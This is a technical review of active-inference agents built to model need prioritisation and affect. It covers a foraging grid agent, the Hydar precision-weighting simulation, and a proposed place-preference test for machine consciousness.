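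In symbols, with $g$ for the score of a move on its own,

$$G(a_t) = g(a_t) + \mathbb{E}\,[G(a_{t+1})]$$

where the average runs over the possible observations and over the moves the agent would then be likely to make.

Friston and colleagues compared planning depths using a simulated rat in a maze with a reward in one upper arm and a shock in the other. A cue in the lower arm showed which was which with 95% reliability. When they made the cue slightly unpleasant, a rat that planned two moves ahead still visited it and then collected the reward. A rat that planned only one move ahead stayed in the centre, where it avoided every shock but never got a reward.

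In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) tested which part of the method matters. In their maze, a cue reveals where the goal is, but the agent's next move takes it to a random square, so no fixed sequence of moves is reliable. Sophisticated inference achieved the best outcome in 95 of 100 episodes, and standard planning did so in 12. A version that sought information but couldn't make later moves depend on it visited the cue every time and achieved the best outcome once. Another method did both without searching a tree and succeeded in 98 episodes. Tree search is therefore one way to make conditional plans, and other ways may work as well.

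Planning this way also takes a lot of computation. Hodson and colleagues report that a search four steps deep takes more than 160,000 calls to the search function. Each extra step multiplies the work by about 20, which is consistent with five possible moves and four possible seasons, so a nine-step search would need about half a trillion calls. They stored scores and reused them when different branches led to the same situation, which cut the four-step search to 257 calls.

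A score stored for one path may be wrong for another that reaches the same square at the same time, because the agent may have learned different things on the way. This matters more for a planner that learns along each imagined path. The stored scores also take up a lot of memory, and Hodson and colleagues expect larger worlds to need further approximations.

The planners also save work by ignoring unlikely futures. Friston and colleagues dropped any branch with a probability below 1/16, or 6.25%. An agent that has just seen winter on the hill expects a 5% chance that the season will change on the next step, so its plans would leave that change out. They would include it from the second step, when the chance that the next season has begun reaches 9.5%. Hodson and colleagues quote the original threshold as 0.16. If they used that figure themselves, their agents would plan for a new season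 only from the fourth step.

### Learning inside the imagined branches

A planner that uses sophisticated inference can work out in advance what the agent would believe about the season after visiting the hill. But it keeps the map fixed during the imagined walk, so it can't predict how a visit would improve the map. Sophisticated learning, an algorithm introduced by Hodson and colleagues, adds two steps. First, in every imagined branch, the planner updates the map's counts after each imagined observation and uses the new map for the next imagined step. It discards these changes when the search ends. Second, the planner uses backward smoothing, which means that after an imagined observation it re-estimates which season each earlier step fell in and adjusts the counts to match.

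Suppose the agent has just found food and has no idea which season it is. If it learns nothing more, it can only divide the find equally, adding a quarter of a count to the map for each season. Now suppose the hill is five steps away, and the planner imagines going there and seeing that it is winter. Working backwards, it can be 77% sure that it found the food in winter, so the find would add about three quarters of a count to the map for winter.

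Whichever of the four seasons the agent sees, it can assign the find to a season with the same confidence, so the planner can include this benefit in the trip's value before the agent sets out. If every count starts at one, the third term of the formula is about 0.13 for the evenly divided update and about 0.23 for the sharper one. This difference favours the hill, in addition to the value of knowing the current season.

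A planner that uses only sophisticated inference assigns no value to the better map. So after finding a resource, agents without sophisticated learning usually kept exploring nearby squares they hadn't visited, whereas those with it often went straight to the hill.

### How one need comes before another

A need gets priority when the plans that serve it score best, since no part of this procedure ranks the needs themselves. The scores depend on the agent's surroundings and beliefs as well as on its timers.

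For example, suppose the agent last drank four steps ago and last ate three steps ago. It knows of one square that may have water and one that may have food, each five steps away in opposite directions. It estimates a 40% chance of finding the water and a 90% chance of finding the food. The agent needs water slightly more than food, but the trip to the water should bring only $0.4 \times 9 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3$ points, against $0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 1 = 7.1$ for the food. Visiting the water square would teach the agent more about the season, but at a preference precision of 0.1 that doesn't make up the difference, so the agent goes for the food.

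Now suppose the water timer is at 12 and the food timer at 11, with everything else the same. Going for the food still earns more expected points, 14.3 against 6.2. But an agent that does so can't reach the water before it dies of thirst, and that death now falls within the nine steps the planner examines. Going for the water lowers the chance of dying from near certainty to 60%. If the planner receives the −500 penalty as a raw score, the agent turns towards the water.

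Thirst was one step ahead of hunger in both cases, so a rule that always served the need with the larger timer would have chosen water each time. The agent's choice changed because the planner's predictions now included the danger. This resembles the lecturer who notices a full bladder only when the talk ends or the need becomes acute, although the agent's shift comes entirely from adding up scores.

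### How long the agents survived while learning

In the main experiment, where the agents had to learn the map, Hodson and colleagues ran each algorithm on up to 2,000 series of trials, each with a different random seed. Each series had 120 trials of at most 100 steps. All the planners used the same nine-step search.

The researchers compared the agent with an established method, Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. Both search the same kind of tree and update the map inside each imagined branch, but the established method scores moves only by expected reward. In a second version of that method, the researchers added an exploration bonus proportional to $\sqrt{\ln t / N}$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N$ is the number of visits to a square. The bonus makes rarely visited squares more attractive.

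| Algorithm | Credit for information | Updates the map in imagined branches | Backward smoothing | Survival at trial 20 | Survival at trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated learning | Season and map | Yes | Yes | 27.42 steps | 40.78 steps |
| Sophisticated inference | Season and map | No | No | 24.80 | 37.68 |
| Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning | None | Yes | No | 26.18 | 30.31 |
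| The same with exploration bonus | Rarely visited squares | Yes | No | 24.85 | 27.61 |

These averages are estimates from a statistical model of each learning period. Their standard errors are only 0.08 steps, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

In the first five trials, the reinforcement learners survived slightly longer than the information-seeking agents, probably because the information seekers spent more of their steps going to the hill. By trial 20, sophisticated learning had taken the lead, but plain reinforcement learning was still 1.4 steps ahead of sophisticated inference. Over those 20 trials, survival rose by about 0.27 steps per trial with sophisticated learning and 0.11 with sophisticated inference. Even so, at trial 20 the sophisticated learning agents survived only about seven steps longer than an agent that never finds water.

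The algorithms differed more between trials 21 and 60, when sophisticated inference gained 0.62 steps per trial and sophisticated learning 0.60, while the reinforcement learners gained 0.19 without the bonus and 0.12 with it. At trial 40, sophisticated learning was 35% ahead of plain reinforcement learning but only 8% ahead of sophisticated inference. Hodson and colleagues also report that sophisticated learning converged 40% faster than sophisticated inference. Sophisticated inference already had most of the new algorithm's lead over reinforcement learning, so the new algorithm's main benefit was faster convergence.

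The reinforcement learners did badly because they had no incentive to visit the hill. An agent without a map can't use the season to find food within the next few steps, so a planner that counts only reward assigns no value to checking it. The learners learned mostly from resources they happened to find and from crossing the hill on the way elsewhere. The bonus made things worse because it sent them to rarely visited squares, most of which held nothing, and treated the hill like any other square.

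This result probably depends on how far ahead the agents planned. A reinforcement learner that could search far enough ahead would take into account the food that a better map would eventually bring. Friston and colleagues describe Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning as a limiting case of sophisticated inference. With a nine-step search, the information terms reward the agent immediately for knowledge it may not use until much later.

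The comparison also doesn't show which addition helped sophisticated learning most, because sophisticated learning differs from sophisticated inference in two ways. The reinforcement learners update their maps in imagined branches too, but without backward smoothing. Useful further tests would be a reinforcement learner with smoothing and sophisticated learning without it.

The advantage was smaller when Hodson and colleagues moved the resources. Over the 15 random layouts, with 200 series for each, sophisticated learning averaged 26.23 steps at trial 40 and sophisticated inference 25.04. By trial 110 the averages were 29.25 and 29.35, a difference that chance could easily explain. The early lead therefore doesn't depend on one particular map, but every layout has the same seasons and a hill that reveals them, which suits sophisticated learning. Hodson and colleagues expect the algorithm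 to help mainly in tasks that need long plans and deliberate information gathering, and leave open how it would do on standard reinforcement learning tests.

### How they did when they already knew the world

The algorithms performed more alike when Hodson and colleagues gave the agents full knowledge of the seasons and the map. The agents then had nothing to learn about the model and only had to work out which season it was, so sophisticated learning became the same as sophisticated inference.

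In these runs, all the agents, including the reinforcement learners, often went to the hill first. An agent with a complete map can learn the season there and then go straight to food, so reward alone is enough to make the hill worth visiting. Visiting it therefore doesn't show that an agent uses active inference or has a separate drive to know things.

Expected free energy rewards information whether or not the agent needs it. Friston and colleagues present this as a strength, because it leads an agent to learn more about the world than its current task requires. But when the agent already understands its world, and its hunger, thirst and tiredness grow at every step, a detour to reduce uncertainty can waste time. The experiments support using active inference to learn an unfamiliar world, but they give much less reason to prefer it once the agent has learned that world.

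Hodson and colleagues also used the fully known world to compare planning depths from one to nine steps. Survival kept improving up to nine steps, but they expect little gain beyond four to six because distances on the grid are short.

### Mistakes that confirm themselves

Many agents with sophisticated learning never reached a good strategy. Hodson and colleagues compared the agents' maps with the actual environment and found that they became accurate for every resource in the first season. In the second season, the maps were right about sleep and water but wrong about food. In the third, the agents' beliefs about where to sleep became less accurate over time.

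Hodson and colleagues trace these failures to early mistakes. An agent may record something it found under the wrong season, then return to the same square in that season and find nothing. This should lead it to correct its map, but an empty square can also mean that the season has changed. The more confident the agent is in its map, the more it will favour that explanation.

Suppose the agent's map for winter wrongly gives a square a 90% chance of having food and a 5% chance of being empty, while its maps for other seasons give the square a 50% chance of being empty. The agent sees winter on the hill, walks three steps to the square and finds nothing. On arrival it should have been 86% sure that it was still winter, but finding the square empty lowers that to 38%. The agent therefore records most of the evidence against its mistake under other seasons, and its map for winter hardly changes.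 With a correct map, the same reasoning lets an agent notice a new season without going back to the hill.

Backward smoothing doesn't always solve the problem, because the agent reinterprets the past using the same wrong map. Planning further ahead doesn't always solve it either, because the longer plan is still based on that map. The short survival limits make recovery harder, since an agent that walks to the wrong square may have only a few steps left to find the right one. It then begins the next trial with the same map.

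Hodson and colleagues argue that any Bayesian learner, not just one that uses sophisticated learning, can get stuck this way if it starts with poor beliefs or commits to them too quickly. They suggest resetting the agent's beliefs when its predictions keep failing, or letting it represent and revise its confidence in them.

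## Precision weighting and the Hydar simulation

In Solms's theory, feeling arises when a system revises its confidence. Solms and Friston give an equation for this revision, and Timmer built Hydar to test whether a simulated animal that follows the equation can put one need ahead of another.

The equation detects unreliable sensors well, but on its own it gives the least weight to whichever need has been furthest from its preferred value. This also happens in Hydar's results.

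### The rule for changing precision

For a single signal, Solms and Friston's simplified free energy is

$$F=\tfrac12\left(\omega e^2-\ln\omega\right)$$

where $e$ is the prediction error and $\omega$ its precision. Apart from a constant, this is the surprise of an error of size $e$ when the agent expects its errors to follow a bell curve with variance $1/\omega$. The first term makes errors more costly when the agent is confident. The second makes low confidence costly in itself. Without it, an agent could get rid of the cost of its errors by setting precision to zero and ignoring them all.

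To see how precision should change, we differentiate $F$ with respect to $\omega$ and go in the direction that lowers it:

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=-\frac{\partial F}{\partial\omega}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{\omega}-e^2\right)$$

The variance $1/\omega$ is the squared error the agent currently expects. Precision rises when the actual squared error is smaller than the variance and falls when it is larger. If precision is 1, for example, an error of 0.5 makes it rise at a rate of 0.375, while an error of 2 makes it fall at a rate of 1.5.

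Solms and Friston link a rise in the precision of signals from inside the body to good affect, and a fall to bad affect. When the signals come from the outside world, they call the same process attention. They compare it to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper in physics who lets fast molecules through a door and holds slow ones back. In their view, consciousness is the doorkeeper's activity, and the signals that get through are not conscious by themselves. They link precision in the brain to how strongly certain neurons respond to errors, a response that psychiatric and psychedelic drugs can alter.

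The agent's beliefs and actions both change in proportion to the precision-weighted error, $\omega e$, so doubling the precision of a thirst signal doubles its influence. In Timmer's reading of the theory, the level of precision determines which need comes first, and changes in precision determine whether the agent registers things as good or bad.

### How the rule weakens an urgent need

If an error $e$ stays constant for long enough, its precision $\omega$ settles at $1/e^2$. The weighted error $\omega e$ is then $1/e$, which gets smaller as the error gets larger.

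| Lasting error | Precision | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Suppose an animal has a thirst error of 2 and a hunger error of 0.5, measured on the same scale. Once both precisions have settled, hunger pulls on its behaviour four times as strongly as thirst. If its thirst error then doubles and stays there, the pull towards water halves.

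This makes sense for a sensor, since a thermometer that is always two degrees out deserves less trust than one that is half a degree out. But a lasting error in a need usually means that the body is in trouble, and the rule treats both cases the same because its only input is the size of the error. Timmer makes a similar point in the thesis's discussion, noting that the equation computes precision from incoming errors and can't enforce a precision that the agent wants. Timmer suggests that the equation may be more useful for estimating sensor noise.

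The rule also affects how an agent handles two needs that it can't satisfy together. With $\omega=1/e^2$, the free energy of each signal becomes $\tfrac12+\ln|e|$, so the total for two needs depends on the sum of the logarithms of their errors. Suppose food is at one end of a two-metre tank and warmth at the other. Halfway between them, both errors are 1 and the logarithms add up to zero. Ten centimetres from the food, the errors are 0.1 and 1.9 and the sum is about −1.7. Free energy is therefore highest at the halfway point and falls towards either end.

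In this simple case, an agent that follows the rule would settle on one need and discount the other. This sets priorities, but it favours the need that is already closer to its preferred value, even if the other is more dangerous.

An error counts for a lot when it is new. If thirst has long had an error of 0.5, its precision is 4. When the error jumps to 2, the weighted error rises from 2 to 8. Precision then drops quickly, and after about two units of time the weighted error is down to 1, although the animal is as thirsty as before. Precision recovers much more slowly. If the error goes back to 0.5, precision needs about 48 units of time to regain 90% of what it lost in those two. The length of a time unit is arbitrary, but the difference in speed comes from the equation.

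The link to good and bad feeling has a similar problem. If an error is large but constant, precision stops changing, so the equation yields neither good nor bad feeling. Solms and Friston accept part of this, saying that the quality of feeling changes only when the size of the errors changes. But they also say that affect registers a continuing need and stops at the settling point. The equation does nearly the reverse, because precision stops changing during a long, steady thirst but keeps rising forever, though more and more slowly, when the error is zero.

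### What else could give a need priority

Solms's writings suggest that the equation isn't meant to set priorities by itself. Timmer explains that Solms's 2021 book *The Hidden Spring* describes two stages. The brain first recognises what kind of situation it is in and sets its precisions to the levels it has learned from experience to expect. The equation applies to the second stage, when the brain adjusts those precisions as events unfold.

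Solms gives the example of a flock of sheep he passed while jogging. On a dark winter morning, they nearly fell over each other to get away from him. An hour later, in daylight, they barely looked up. The runner was the same, but in the dark the sheep gave priority to a possible threat.

Solms and Friston also say that when a bodily variable's deviation from its preferred value passes a threshold, cells that detect the need trigger arousal from the brainstem. They equate arousal with precision, so on this account a large deviation should raise precision. But the equation lowers the precision of a signal whose error is larger than expected.

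These two claims are compatible if they concern different precisions. Solms and Friston say that every sensation, and every level of the brain's model, has its own precision. A thirsty animal could lose confidence that things will turn out well while its thirst signal gets stronger. The equation might then explain why thirst feels bad, but not why it takes priority over other needs.

Solms and Friston add that an organism can't safely adjust vital settings such as its preferred core temperature. A very precise preference would protect that setting, since an animal that keeps it won't come to accept a dangerous fever as normal. But all vital needs require this protection, so it doesn't determine which of them should take priority when they conflict.

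One way to add context to the equation would be to pull precision towards a level $\omega_c$ that suits the situation:

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{\omega}-e^2\right)-k(\omega-\omega_c)$$

The thirsty animal in the earlier example has errors of 2 for thirst and 0.5 for hunger. If $k$ is 1 and the context sets $\omega_c$ to 4 for thirst and 1 for hunger, the weighted errors settle at about 4.4 and 0.6. Thirst now comes first, as it should, but because of the values chosen for $\omega_c$, and a full theory would have to explain how the brain arrives at them. This extra term is only an illustration, and neither the 2018 equation nor Hydar includes it.

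In the AffectWorld experiments, agents often survived longer by sensing their most pressing need most precisely, whereas the 2018 equation lowers precision when an error persists.

### How Hydar works

Hydar is a simplified version of the hydra, a small freshwater animal with a very simple nervous system. The biologists Christophe Dupre and Rafael Yuste found that the hydra has separate networks of neurons for different behaviours. This inspired Timmer to give Hydar one module for food and another for temperature.

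Hydar lives in a column of water and can only move up or down. Its food and temperature readings both equal its depth in metres. It prefers a temperature reading of 0, which it gets at the surface, and a food reading of 2, which it gets at a depth of 2 m, so it can never satisfy both preferences at once.

Hydar's needs are simpler than the foraging agent's. Hunger depends only on Hydar's location, so it doesn't grow with time, and Hydar has no store of food to use up. It also has no survival limits and can't die.

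Each need has three precisions: one for an internal sensor, one for an external sensor and one for the preference, which Timmer calls a prior. They affect movement in three steps:

1. Hydar estimates its internal state. The estimate falls between the internal reading and the preferred value, and is closer to whichever has the higher precision. At a depth of 1 m, for example, with a precision of 10 for the preference and 5 for the sensor, Hydar estimates its temperature at about a third, although the reading is 1.
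2. The estimate also serves as a target. Each module expects Hydar to be moving towards its own target at a certain speed.
3. Hydar adjusts its actual speed towards an average of the two expected speeds, weighted by the precisions of the external sensors.

Only errors from the external sensors enter the third step directly. The internal sensors can influence movement only by shifting the targets. Timmer added no noise to the internal sensors, so a large internal error means Hydar's estimate of its own body is wrong.

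The two experiments used these precisions:

| Signal | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for food | Set by hand: 0.3, rising to 30, then 3 | Starts at 10, follows the equation |
| Preference for temperature | Set by hand: 3 throughout | Starts at 10, follows the equation |
| Both internal sensors | Start at 5, follow the equation | Start at 5, follow the equation |
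| Both external sensors | Start at 5, follow the equation | Start at 5, follow the equation |
| Added noise | None | In one external sensor at a time |

### The first experiment: making food more important

Each run lasts 1,000 units of time. In the first experiment, the food preference starts with a tenth of the precision of the temperature preference, and Hydar moves towards the surface. From time 250 to time 750, Timmer raises the precision of the food preference steadily from 0.3 to 30 to represent growing hunger. Hydar sinks, and passes the halfway depth of 1 m once food has the higher precision. At time 750, Timmer sets the two precisions equal, as if Hydar had eaten enough, and Hydar settles at 1 m.

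This shows that precision can work as a priority setting, because Hydar moves towards whichever preference has the higher precision. But Timmer set the increase by hand and switched the equation off for both preferences. The equation would probably not have produced the same increase. Near the surface, Hydar is almost 2 m from its preferred depth for food, and a lasting error of 2 corresponds to a precision of 0.25, far below 30.

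Timmer acknowledges this gap and offers two ways to close it. A model with many more levels might produce the increase from the equation alone. Alternatively, the brain may infer some precisions from errors and set others directly, according to what it needs, by releasing chemicals that change how strongly neurons respond. The second idea resembles the first stage in *The Hidden Spring*.

The equation still controlled the internal sensors in this experiment, and Timmer interprets their rising precision as positive valence. Early in the run, the preference for food is so weak that Hydar's estimate of its food level follows the sensor closely. This keeps the internal error small, so the food sensor's precision rises, which Timmer's interpretation treats as positive valence even though Hydar is far from food. The prediction error can shrink either because the agent has found food or because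 it has stopped expecting any.

### The second experiment: noise in one sensor

In the second experiment, all six precisions follow the equation. The two needs start out equal and Hydar stays at 1 m. At time 200, Timmer adds random noise with a variance of 0.25 to the external temperature sensor, as turbulent water might. Hydar sinks towards its preferred depth for food. At time 500, Timmer moves the noise to the external food sensor, as if the water had become too murky to see the bottom. Hydar then rises towards the surface.

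The table gives the variance that Hydar estimated for each sensor, averaged over a late part of each noisy period. High variance means low precision.

| Sensor | Noise in temperature sensor (time 430–500) | Noise in food sensor (time 800–1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| External temperature | 1.54 | 0.04 |
| External food | 0.04 | 1.60 |
| Internal temperature | 3.53 | 0.08 |
| Internal food | 0.10 | 3.58 |

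The four large estimates are within 0.2% of the values Timmer measured from the errors. The small ones are still far too high. For the external food sensor, the measured value in the first period was about 0.000005, but the estimate was 0.04. Timmer says the estimate was still converging, but the equation raises precision so slowly that the estimate would need more than ten billion units of time to reach the measured value.

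The noise accounts for only 0.25 of the 1.54 estimated for the external temperature sensor. Nearly all the rest comes from Hydar's own movement away from its preferred temperature. The noise starts the process by lowering the sensor's precision, which makes Hydar sink. As it sinks, its temperature reading moves further from the temperature module's expected value. This lowers the sensor's precision again, and Hydar sinks further.

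The internal temperature sensor shows the problem with the equation most clearly. Timmer added no noise to it, but by the end of the first noisy period it had the lowest precision of the four sensors, about 0.28. Hydar was nearly 2 m from its preferred temperature, but its estimate of its own temperature had stayed close to the preferred value and was wrong by about 1.9. The weighted error was therefore about 0.53, as the $1/e$ rule predicts. The equation assigned low precision to an accurate sensor while Hydar was failing to meet the need that sensor measured.

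Hydar relied on its preference more than on its body, largely because the precisions started at 10 for the preferences and 5 for the sensors. Timmer observes that high starting precisions tend to stay high because Hydar does more to correct the errors that come with them.

In Timmer's interpretation, Hydar experiences negative affect about temperature and positive affect about food, and food, the need it has just satisfied, is more salient. Following the clearer sensor can be sensible when an animal has no good information about its other need. But an animal that cannot survive extreme temperatures could die this way, a risk Hydar never faces.

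Hydar did return to the surface when the noise moved to the food sensor, but the thesis's equations suggest that this depended on the size of its world. If Hydar is a distance $d$ from its temperature target, the error of a noise-free external sensor settles at $d/(1+\omega)$. Precision then rises as long as

$$\frac{(1+\omega)^2}{\omega}>d^2$$

The left-hand side is always at least 4, so precision always recovers when $d$ is below 2. The preferred depths are exactly 2 m apart, which keeps Hydar just within this range. If they were 3 m apart, the precision of the temperature sensor would stay at about 0.16, and Hydar would stay near the food even after its temperature sensor had become perfectly clear and its food sensor noisy.

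The experiments also have no comparison agent. Timmer says that Hydar would have stayed at 1 m if it hadn't estimated the noise. This is likely, because the noise affects only the position readings, while Hydar's action depends on errors in speed. But the thesis doesn't report a run with fixed precisions to confirm it. The published code also doesn't calculate free energy. The line for it is switched off, with a note in Dutch that it still needs improving. Timmer acknowledges not having checked closely whether Hydar always reached the lowest free energy.

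### Which agents infer precision

Hydar infers four precisions in the first experiment and six in the second. The main text and appendix of the paper by Hodson and colleagues describe no inferred precision for the foraging agent, only the fixed preference precision.

The foraging agent doesn't have Hydar's problem with neglected needs, because its timers give a need more weight the longer the agent neglects it. This weighting suits an animal's situation better than the equation does, but it isn't based on inferred confidence.

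According to Solms and colleagues, the 2026 agent adjusts its confidence in its policies, which is different from confidence in a bodily signal. An agent can lose confidence in its plan for finding water without giving thirst less weight. The difficulty with the 2018 equation therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the newer agent.

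## An agent that must infer the state of its own body

Unlike the foraging agent, the 2026 agent has to infer how thirsty it is from limited signals, so it can be wrong about its own body as well as about the world. Solms and colleagues think this could give the agent a point of view, and predict it would make the agent susceptible to the simulated equivalent of a drug.

They haven't reported a run that tests the prediction, and they describe only the minimal agent that the argument needs.

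### A body outside the agent

Separate simulators track the true state of the world and of the agent's body. At each time step, they send the agent a limited set of observations about its surroundings and its body. The agent updates its beliefs and sends back an action. They exchange nothing else. The agent's side contains its generative model, its preferences and its beliefs, including its confidence in each plan it might follow.

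This interface is the agent's Markov blanket, a term from statistics for a set of variables that separates others from each other:

$$p(\text{beliefs},\text{body}\mid\text{blanket})=p(\text{beliefs}\mid\text{blanket})\;p(\text{body}\mid\text{blanket})$$

Suppose the body simulator has the agent's water level at 3 out of 10. Someone with a record of the agent's observations and actions could work out what the agent believes about its water. Knowing the true level wouldn't help, because it can affect the agent only through observations already in the record. The record has to cover the agent's whole history, since its beliefs also depend on what it sensed earlier.

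Solms and colleagues say their agent is in many ways similar to a program that learns a computer game, which also receives observations and returns moves. In their agent, unlike the foraging agent, the body also lies outside the blanket, so the agent has to infer its hunger much as the foraging agent infers the season.

Solms and colleagues compare this to the human brain, which weighs about 1.5 kg and has to keep track of a 70 kg body with some 30 trillion cells through about 10 million sensory neurons. More detailed sensing would use more energy, and a simpler model is usually accurate enough to survive on. But with a simpler model, something can seem to meet a need without doing so.

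### How long a mistake about thirst can last

Suppose the agent drinks at a spring that has always relieved its thirst, but this time the spring gives no water. Based on experience, the agent is 95% sure it's no longer thirsty. At each step, its body then sends a "thirsty" or "not thirsty" signal that is right 65% of the time.

One "thirsty" reading lowers the agent's confidence that it has drunk enough from 95% to 91%. Four in a row lower it to 61%, and a fifth reading brings it below 50%. Because some readings will wrongly support its belief, the agent takes about 17 steps on average to change its mind. If the signal were right 90% of the time, it would take two or three.

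If the agent had the foraging agent's water limit of 20 steps, it could easily die before correcting this mistake. It would also have to learn that the spring no longer works, or it would be just as confident after its next visit. How often it returns therefore depends on how accurate its bodily signals are and how quickly it revises what it expects of a place. Its designers choose the accuracy of the signals and can influence the speed of revision, but the case study gives no figures for either.

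### Choosing a need and checking the plan

As Solms and colleagues describe it, the agent repeats the following cycle:

1. It infers which need is most pressing, taking into account its other needs, the opportunities it detects now and those it expects later.
2. It chooses a plan for meeting that need.
3. While carrying out the plan, it compares what happens in its body and in the world with what it expected.
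4. It adjusts its confidence in the plan, and changes course if another plan now looks better.
5. It handles its other needs with stereotyped routines whose confidence levels stay fixed, and keeps reassessing which need should come first.

The agent prioritizes the need that, if addressed, would most increase its confidence that it will survive, which in this framework means the lowest expected free energy. As with the foraging agent, the prioritized need isn't necessarily the largest.

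Solms explains the role of confidence in Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation with Mark Solms and Chris Fields #4*, an undated discussion with the biologist Michael Levin. As suffocation gets worse, an animal becomes more confident in the alarm signal and less confident in what it is doing, so it tries something else. If that helps, the alarm eases and the animal becomes more confident in the new action.

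This would avoid the problem with the 2018 equation, which gives a signal less weight when its error persists. But it needs a rule that makes confidence in the alarm rise while confidence in the plan falls. Solms doesn't give such a rule in the conversation, and the case study is mostly about confidence in plans.

It's also unclear how the fixed routines would work on a grid. An animal can breathe without thinking about it while it runs from a predator, but an agent can't walk to food and water at the same time if they're on different squares. A routine for thirst would have to wait or take over the agent's movements. Routines make more sense for a need like air in AffectWorld, the grid in the team's August paper, because air recovers automatically whenever the agent is on land.

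The case study says the agent has three competing needs but doesn't name them. In the conversation with Levin, Solms describes an agent that needs energy, has to avoid damage from bumping into things, and must rest to repair that damage, which keeps it from looking for energy. He calls these needs "ciphers" that the team chose because they would compete. By September 2025, when Solms spoke to PRISM, the agent lived in a grid world like the foraging agent's, with four seasons and a hill.

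### Uncertainty that the agent doesn't observe

Solms and colleagues often write that the agent senses and adjusts its own uncertainty, but they note in a footnote that, in the current version, this uncertainty "is not itself an observation". It is a property of the agent's beliefs, and it mainly makes the agent look for information. The agent's confidence changes in response to new observations, and the agent doesn't represent its uncertainty separately.

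For example, suppose the agent is comparing two plans with expected free energies (G) of 2 and 3. Under a standard rule, it chooses each plan with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, so the probabilities are 73% and 27%. It then fails to find something the first plan led it to expect, which worsens that plan's G from 2 to 4 and swaps the probabilities. The agent is now less confident in its original plan, but no part of the program has measured this drop in confidence.

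In the burning building, feeling is supposed to let an animal register that things are getting worse. A fall in the agent's confidence changes its behavior, but the agent gets no information about the fall itself. If registering a change in confidence requires more than being affected by it, the current agent doesn't register the change. The designers could add a signal that reports the agent's confidence back to it, and the footnote allows for later versions to differ.

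### Why researchers give drugs to fish

An animal that regularly finds food in one part of its tank will start spending more time there, which psychologists call conditioned place preference. Solms and colleagues accept that this can happen without feeling, because evolution has prepared animals to follow food and learning accounts for the rest.

Solms and colleagues are more interested in cases where the place offers a drug. Cocaine doesn't nourish a zebrafish, and evolution hasn't prepared the fish to look for it. If the fish still returns to where it received the drug, the natural explanation is that it liked the feeling. They call this hedonic place preference. They add that vertebrates have different brain circuits for eating from hunger and eating for taste, and that people report pleasure with the second kind of eating.

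*Nicotine-induced conditioned place preference involves dynamic changes in DNA methylation and hydroxymethylation* describes a typical procedure with zebrafish. The tank has a light-brown half and a white half with black dots. On the first day, researchers measure where each fish spends its time. On each of the next three days, they confine it for 20 minutes to the half it preferred, then for 20 minutes to the other half with nicotine in the water. A control group gets the same treatment without nicotine. On the fifth day, each fish swims freely in clean water, and the researchers measure its preference again.

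The nicotine is paired with the half the fish liked less, so an existing preference can't explain a move towards it. The water contains no drug during the final test, so the fish has to rely on what it has learned about the place.

Researchers use similar procedures with mammals. In *Mapping functional traces of opioid memories in the rat brain*, twelve rats received saline in one chamber and morphine in another over six days. The researchers counted a rat as a "learner" only if it spent more time in the morphine chamber than it had before, and more than half its time there overall.

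At a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, hedonic place preference won a straw poll on which single test gives the most convincing evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. The 27 invited participants included Solms and Nicholas Humphrey. Solms and colleagues stress that the poll was informal and doesn't make this the best test, but they consider the test a good place to start with an agent built around affect.

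Solms told PRISM that it was ironic to look for irrational behaviour as evidence of feeling. He used sex as a comparison: it is pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but people mostly have it for pleasure and often try to avoid reproducing.

### The same test for an artificial agent

For the agent, the "drug" is a set of signals that used to predict relief but no longer do. Suppose a signal has always meant food, and the experimenters now produce it where there is none. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent will take the signal as an opportunity to reduce its hunger and move towards it. Near the signal, the agent will put hunger first because it wrongly infers that hunger is its most salient need. It will keep returning because it believes it's getting closer to its preferred state. Meanwhile, its actual need keeps growing, and the signals from its body should eventually outweigh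 the misleading ones and make it stop.

Solms and colleagues argue that the agent can make this mistake only because the Markov blanket separates its beliefs about its needs from the actual state of its body. Uncertainty about those beliefs then drives what the agent does. Experience also matters, so two agents with the same program could come to prefer different places. The program is deterministic, but Solms and colleagues suggest that uncertainty could make the agent feel that its choices are free.

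This account combines a mistake about the world with a mistake about the body. An agent that expects food where there is none is wrong about the world. The foraging agent makes much the same mistake when it walks to winter's water square after winter has ended, and it could do so even if it knew the exact state of its body. But an agent that has eaten nothing and believes it is less hungry is wrong about its body. This better explains why it would keep returning, because if it knew exactly how hungry it was, it could tell after one visit that the place hadn't helped.

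The agent's test also differs from the zebrafish test. Cocaine never provided the fish with nourishment, whereas the signals in the agent's test used to lead to real relief. The agent is more like a fish that returns to a feeding place after the food has gone, and Solms and colleagues accept that a preference based on food doesn't require feeling. The fish also take the final test without the drug, while the agent is predicted to respond to misleading signals that are still present. The experimenters could match the fish test more closely by removing the signals after training and checking whether the agent still preferred the place.

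They could also introduce something more like a drug, which would directly change the agent's bodily signals so that a need seemed smaller than it was. The interface allows this because the body simulator could send a false reading.

Solms and colleagues expect critics to say that such a test would only show that someone can hijack the agent's reward signal. They reply that human addiction could be described the same way, and that any behaviour, human or artificial, must have some mechanism. In their view, the question is whether this particular mechanism could be a basis for consciousness.

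Ordinary reward learning can produce similar behaviour. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) describes programs that learned to play the video game Snake with both healthy seeds and "drug" seeds. They ate slightly more of the drug seeds and ended up with lower total rewards than programs trained without drug seeds. But the drug seeds gave a larger immediate reward, so a program could prefer them without a false belief about a body. The 2026 agent, by contrast, is supposed to return because it wrongly believes its need is being met.

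### Two agents without experience

Solms and colleagues give two examples to show that the behaviour isn't decisive. Both are "zombies", the philosophical term for something that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experience.

One zombie, which has no felt uncertainty, detects that the "cocaine" has no nutritional value and stops going there. The other has a faulty sensor that registers the cocaine as nutritious, so it keeps returning. It passes the test without having any uncertainty or experience, but soon runs out of fuel.

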